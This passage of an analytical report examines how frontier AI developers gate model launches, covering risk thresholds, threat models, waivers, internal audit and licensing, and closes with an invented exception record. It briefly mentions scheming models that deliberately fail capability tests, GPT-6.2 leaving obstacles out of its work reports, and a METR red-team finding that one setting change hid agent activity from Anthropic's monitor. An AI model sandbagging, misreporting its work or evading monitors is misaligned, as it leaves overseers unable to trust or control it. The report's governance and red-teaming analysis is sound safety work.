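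The same gap makes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra hard to interpret. Jain explained the decision, but the reports by Rai and Mint do not say who made it. The case would be strong evidence that OpenAI's reviewers can stop a launch if Jain's team refused and the product's managers objected, but much weaker evidence if everyone agreed that the model was not ready.

In its two statements about Fable 5, Anthropic discusses the safeguards at length but does not name the people who approved the June launch. Its policy assigns that judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose names are easy to find, but it is harder to learn whether either had doubts. It is also harder to learn whether the case for launch relied so heavily on rival models' capabilities that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve it too. Anthropic did argue on June 12 that its safeguards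 made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models".

Exceptions are even less visible. Infobae's and Zvi's accounts of GPT-6.2 describe a known fault in how the models report their work, and OpenAI's promise to investigate it. Neither account mentions a deadline for fixing the fault, a named manager who accepted it in the meantime, or a date by which that decision must be reviewed. OpenAI may record these details internally. If it does not, it could ship GPT-6.3 with the same fault without anyone having to explain why it remains.

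## Which parts of the gate carry over to frontier models

An AI developer could copy the paperwork of Microsoft's gate without new research, but the conditions that made it useful would be harder to reproduce. Microsoft's reviewers had a standard for judging known flaws, and they usually applied it before most customers had the product. Microsoft could also repair the product after release, and the harm from a bad decision fell mainly on people who had chosen to use its software.

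### A bar for abilities

The bug bar worked partly because a team set it early and could not relax it to meet a release date. A developer can set limits for a model in the same way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe two kinds besides capability thresholds:

- A *compute threshold* is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it is best for picking out models that need a closer look.

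- A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a costly cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points.

Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

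Koessler and colleagues think such limits could stop companies from talking themselves into accepting a risk, which is close to Sullivan's reason for forbidding teams to relax the bug bar. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base a launch decision on, so they recommend using the limits indirectly. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how a model could cause harm and how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed that limit. That level of capability becomes the threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on whether a model has reached it.

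The comparison with the bug bar does not extend to discovery. A Microsoft engineer applied the bar to a flaw that somebody had already found, whereas an AI developer has to detect a dangerous ability before it can apply a threshold. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives several reasons why tests may miss such an ability. The company may not test for it at all, or a laboratory result may not hold in the outside world. The people who run the tests have often built the model and want to release it. Further training or connections to other software may also add to the model's abilities later.

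Testers can miss a model's ability purely by chance. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. Testers who make 50 separate attempts have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.98^50). A criminal who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

Testers can reduce this error by making more attempts, unless the model holds back on purpose. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, are especially concerned about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A scheming model could deliberately fail a test of weapons knowledge, so the developer can trust the other test results only if it has ruled out scheming.

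Developers can deal with part of this problem by leaving room for error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that either model had reached it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should include a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that users get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers often leave the margin out. With a margin, a capability threshold can do much of what the bug bar does, but only for capabilities that have already been listed.

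### When a threat model is complete

A Microsoft team could aim for a complete threat model because it started from a diagram of its own software. It was finished when it had covered every part of the diagram, even if it had overlooked something.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that people who study AI risk often use the term "threat model" differently from people in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity it describes threats to a system, but in work on frontier AI it may describe threats from the system to society. There is no diagram of society with the trust boundaries marked, so the list of threats to society has no natural end.

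Ziosi and colleagues describe one new method that divides a representative scenario into steps. Researchers estimate how often each step would succeed without AI, then use test results to estimate how much a model would help. Suppose a gang attacks small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang has a 50 percent chance of finding useful email addresses, a 40 percent chance of then writing software that works, and a 20 percent chance of then tricking an employee into opening it, so the whole attack succeeds 4 percent of the time. If a model writes better emails and raises the chance of tricking an employee to 40 percent, the attack's chance of success doubles to 8 percent.

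A reviewer could ask for the test behind each of those numbers. But the method covers only the scenarios someone chose. Ziosi and colleagues say that capturing the connections between different dangers is an open problem, especially where there is little history to learn from.

"Complete" therefore needs a narrower meaning for AI. None of these authors proposes one, but Microsoft's practice suggests a definition that a reviewer could apply. A threat model would be complete if:

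- it covers every scenario on a list that the company published before testing began;
- it covers every setting in which the model will run, including training and staff use;
- it gives a test or safeguard for each step of each scenario;
- it lists the scenarios the company left out, with reasons;
- outsiders have had a chance to add to the list.

An advisor could then reject a threat model because one step had no test, without claiming to know every way a model could do harm.

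A tidy list of threats can create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider safety cases less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and Microsoft's threat models were never exhaustive. It is sensible to require a completed threat model before a team asks to launch, but having one is weak evidence that the launch is safe.

### More than one gate

Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A powerful model can endanger the public before its release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it pursues unintended aims while still in training. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*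 (2026). A gate at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

The natural answer is to have several gates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests four possible checkpoints before release for a single project to build AGI. Adding Microsoft's gate makes five. The reviewer would answer a different question at each one, such as those below.

- **Before training:** Could the company protect the finished model from thieves?
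- **After the main stage of training:** Which dangerous abilities has the model gained?
- **Before staff use it:** Would the model sabotage the work they give it?
- **Before it receives new permissions:** What could it damage with access to the company's code?
- **Before public release:** Can customers get around the safeguards?

Stix and colleagues describe in more detail the gate a model passes before staff can use it. The developer first tests the model for scheming and other dangers. The results determine who may use it and for what, so security researchers might have full access while the sales team has none. An oversight board makes the final decision and can revisit permissions after a near miss.

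More gates also mean more work, so a developer that updates its models constantly could end up with five gates, each as thin as the reviews Microsoft's agile teams went through every sprint. Harm can also occur between gates. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse than release, because a company that stops offering a model still has it, and someone could steal it.

Monitoring has to cover the time between gates, and a monitor can have unnoticed gaps. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes the task as imagining being an evil version of Claude and working out how to start a rogue operation inside the company.

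*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one weakness that METR found. The monitor covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so the monitor no longer covered it.

A reviewer who asked only whether Anthropic had a monitor would have been satisfied. Each gate should therefore include a test in which reviewers attack the safeguards as they actually run. Such tests take time, so a developer would probably do better to hold a demanding review whenever a model gains important new permissions than a light one at every update.

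### When a promise to fix it later makes sense

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it from everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or switch off a single function. Launching with a known fault is therefore more reasonable, provided the company monitors the model for problems and is willing to act.

Withdrawing a model, however, doesn't repair it or undo what people have already done with it. Someone who has learned to make a poison still knows how after the model goes offline. Repairing a model may also be less exact than repairing ordinary software. A Microsoft programmer could correct the code that caused a buffer overflow, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter. The developer then has to check for new problems, such as the interruptions caused by Anthropic's filter for Fable 5.

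Fixing problems after release is hardest to justify when a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training. As Schuett notes, nobody can take such a model back, and users can train away its safeguards. If the company finds a serious weakness in a safeguard test a month after release, it can publish a warning and a better model, but the weak one remains in circulation. A developer should therefore complete every important safeguard test before it publishes weights.

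For a hosted model, promising to fix a fault later seems reasonable under four conditions, which adapt Microsoft's practice and do not come from these authors. Any harm in the meantime should be limited and mostly reversible. The company should be able to detect that harm and to switch off the affected function for everyone. It should also have set a date for switching the function off if the fix is not ready. GPT-6.2's tendency to leave obstacles out of its reports probably meets the first condition in ordinary office work, where a user can check the result. A weak filter on questions about biological weapons does not meet it, however fast the company could respond.

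### Waivers when one mistake could be catastrophic

An exception that expires makes managers admit that work is unfinished and decide again later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outside auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

An exception for an AI model could likewise expire on a set date or when the assumption behind it stops being true, whichever comes first. Suppose a company grants an exception until June on the assumption that its model cannot run code. If the model gets a tool for running code in April, the exception should end in April.

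An expiry date limits how long a risk lasts, but that helps little if a single event could kill thousands of people, because it could happen on the first day. Small risks also add up. If each exception adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, a three-month exception adds about 0.3 percent, and an executive might be willing to approve it. If five developers each approve two of these a year, the total is about 3 percent, although no executive has approved more than 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence.

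Competition also weakens escalation, because the head of an AI company may feel pressure from rivals more than anyone lower down. Schuett notes that a pause would be extremely costly, so those involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. When an exception expires, the competition remains, so the argument for signing is as strong as before.

Limiting what anyone can waive would be better than requiring more signatures. Ziosi and colleagues describe a traditional approach called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It separates risks into those that nothing can justify, those a company should reduce where practicable, and those low enough to accept. They do not apply it to waivers, but it suggests a clear rule that managers could grant exceptions only for risks that nobody considers intolerable. A developer could then get an exception for an unfinished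 test of whether its model reports mistakes, but nobody could approve one for an unfinished test of the filter meant to block help with biological weapons.

One unacceptable risk should probably make a whole model unacceptable, even if the developer argues that the model makes the world safer overall. Ziosi and colleagues leave this question open. Risk managers also have a principle that could support the developer, called "globally at least equivalent", under which a company may accept a greater risk in one place if it achieves an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. A developer could argue, for example, that better defenses against hackers make up for slightly more dangerous knowledge of biology, but safer software would not compensate the victims of a biological attack.

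A ban on some waivers lasts only as long as someone enforces it, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows. If a company can rewrite the rule, it will probably be weakest when the company faces the most competition.

### Whether a reviewer can refuse

An AI developer could give a reviewer the same power to refuse a signature that Microsoft's security advisors had. Schuett gives an example of when this power would be needed, in which an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

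Schuett wants developers to set up *internal audit*, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of the executives. He recommends that the people who build and sell a product be responsible for its risks, and that specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors do neither job, so they can tell the board how far to trust what both groups report. They could also protect the engineer by taking the concern to the board.

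This arrangement separates coaching from judging, whereas Microsoft's central security team did both. An AI developer could make this improvement without solving any technical problem.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people understand both auditing and AI. Even a board may not prevail over executives. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and some members reportedly believed that he had withheld important information. Several members then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

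An employee can therefore refuse to certify a model, but probably cannot stop a chief executive who is determined to release it. The refusal would still be useful if the company's rules required either the reviewer's certificate or a written decision to overrule her. The board should receive that decision with her reasons attached, so that her dissent is on record.

Some developers have not yet published basic information about who is responsible for risks and launch decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they name an owner for every major risk, and it gives one framework zero percent on this criterion. The same framework gets 50 percent for its launch rules because it sets out when to deploy a model but does not make clear who decides.

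### Accepting a risk for other people

Even a company with excellent reviewers has to decide how much danger to impose on others. Koessler and colleagues write that companies necessarily accept some risk when they make these decisions, and give the example of a launch that causes a 0.01 percent increase in the risk of a malicious person acquiring a biological weapon. The victims of an attack might never have used the model. METR objects that developers who work in secret put the public at risk without its knowledge or consent.

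A company can rightly say in its defense that it understands its model better than anyone else, and that societies let businesses do many things that endanger bystanders. But Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set such limits for AI. Setting one requires deciding how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and what to do when the estimates are uncertain. Building the model gives an engineer no special authority on those questions. It would be sensible for the company to gather evidence about its model and for a public body to decide how much risk is too much.

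### Internal review, outside audit or a public license

The table compares three ways to check a launch decision. A license here means official permission that a developer must get before training, using or releasing a model.

| Question | Internal review | Outside audit | Public license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Employees, ideally reporting to the board | Independent experts | A government agency |
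| What can they see? | Nearly everything, if colleagues cooperate | Whatever a contract or law lets them see | Whatever the law makes the developer submit |
| What can they do? | Refuse to certify and appeal to the board | Publish findings and alert the board or government | Refuse permission |
| What is the main weakness? | Managers can put pressure on them | They usually cannot stop a launch | They may know less than the developer |

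Internal review is necessary in any case, because employees can act quickly and know the systems best. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how often a company should audit itself, given that findings go out of date quickly but constant audits slow everyone down.

Outside auditors are harder for a company to pressure, but they depend on access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception by it. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit leaves some room for a company to mislead its auditor.

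Placing evaluators inside a company would help. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their paper proposes that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A senior employee would have to answer for the company's response, and serious concerns would go to the board and, if it failed to act, to the government. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the company, so the paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere review their findings.

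None of this gives an outsider the power to say no, as the rules in some industries do. In the United States, for example, a company cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Stix and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes cases a government agency could review and veto some decisions about a model's internal use, which comes close to a license.

One argument against licensing, from Brundage and colleagues, is that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. The order that took Fable 5 offline also shows how disruptive an official veto can be without a clear procedure. But licensing is more practical because only a few companies build frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the government can therefore track their work without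 a massive increase in its capacity, though the paper itself proposes private governance.

An agency would need good information to grant a license. California, New York and the EU already call for reports on internal use that describe the remaining risks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that existing rules do not specify what those reports should contain. Governments could specify the contents before they decide whether to require licenses.

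Licensing every update would overwhelm an agency and delay harmless changes. Licensing makes more sense for the few decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, because a company's own sign-off is least adequate there. Internal review and outside audit could cover the rest.

### An exception record for an invented release

METR's (2025) template safety framework has separate headings for accepting risk and for the effectiveness of safeguards. An exception record covers both for one decision. The record below adapts Microsoft's fields to an invented model, Heron 3, whose developer has not finished testing a filter that blocks requests for hacking help. Tests suggest the model could help a criminal break into a small company's network but not cause a catastrophe, so an exception is at least possible.

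| Field | Entry | Evidence or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement missed | Experts must spend 300 hours trying to get hacking help by hiding requests in uploaded files; they have spent 60 | Evidence: the test plan and logs |
| Release | From April 6, to 40 business customers, on the developer's own servers; the weights stay private | Evidence: the access list and server settings |
| Reason | Testing began late, and customers want to upload files from the first day | Evidence of the delay; judgment that it justifies an exception |
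| Results so far | Testers got past the filter in two ways, and engineers blocked both | Evidence: the logs and repeat tests |
| Possible harm | A customer, or a thief using a customer's account, gets help to break into a small company's network | Judgment, based partly on ability tests |
| Likelihood | Low | Judgment |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly companies that do not use Heron 3 and have not agreed to the risk | Judgment: nobody can identify them in advance |
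| Interim measures | Each customer may upload 20 files a day, and staff investigate every alert within an hour | Evidence that the measures work as described; judgment that they are enough |
| Repair plan | Finish the tests by April 24 and fix any weaknesses by May 8 | Evidence that staff are available; judgment that two weeks will be enough for repairs |
| Expiry | May 15, when uploads switch off automatically | Evidence: a trial of the switch |
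| Earlier review | If someone gets past the filter, a thief takes over an account, or the model gains a tool for running code | Evidence that one of these has happened; judgment about which events to list |
| Reviewer's advice | Release Heron 3 without uploads until the tests are finished | Judgment, in the reviewer's own words |
| Approval | The chief executive, on April 2, with a copy to the board | Evidence of who signed; judgment that the benefit outweighs the risk |
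| Renewal | Only the board can extend the exception | Evidence: the company's rules |

The company can support most entries about its own work with logs, settings and signatures, but most entries about what might happen to other people depend on judgment. An auditor could quickly confirm all the evidence and still not know whether a rating of "Low" was right.

That judgment can at least be checked against the evidence. Testers found two ways past the filter in 60 hours. At the same rate, they would find eight more in the remaining 240. The actual number could be lower if they have already found the easiest ones, or higher if they get better with practice. Either way, the results give little support for calling the likelihood low, and they appear on the same page that the chief executive signs.

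The reviewer's advice is better than the decision, because most customers could use Heron 3 without uploading files for a few weeks, and the company would have its answer by April 24. If the company had planned to publish the weights, the automatic switch on May 15 would be useless, and there would be no case for an exception.
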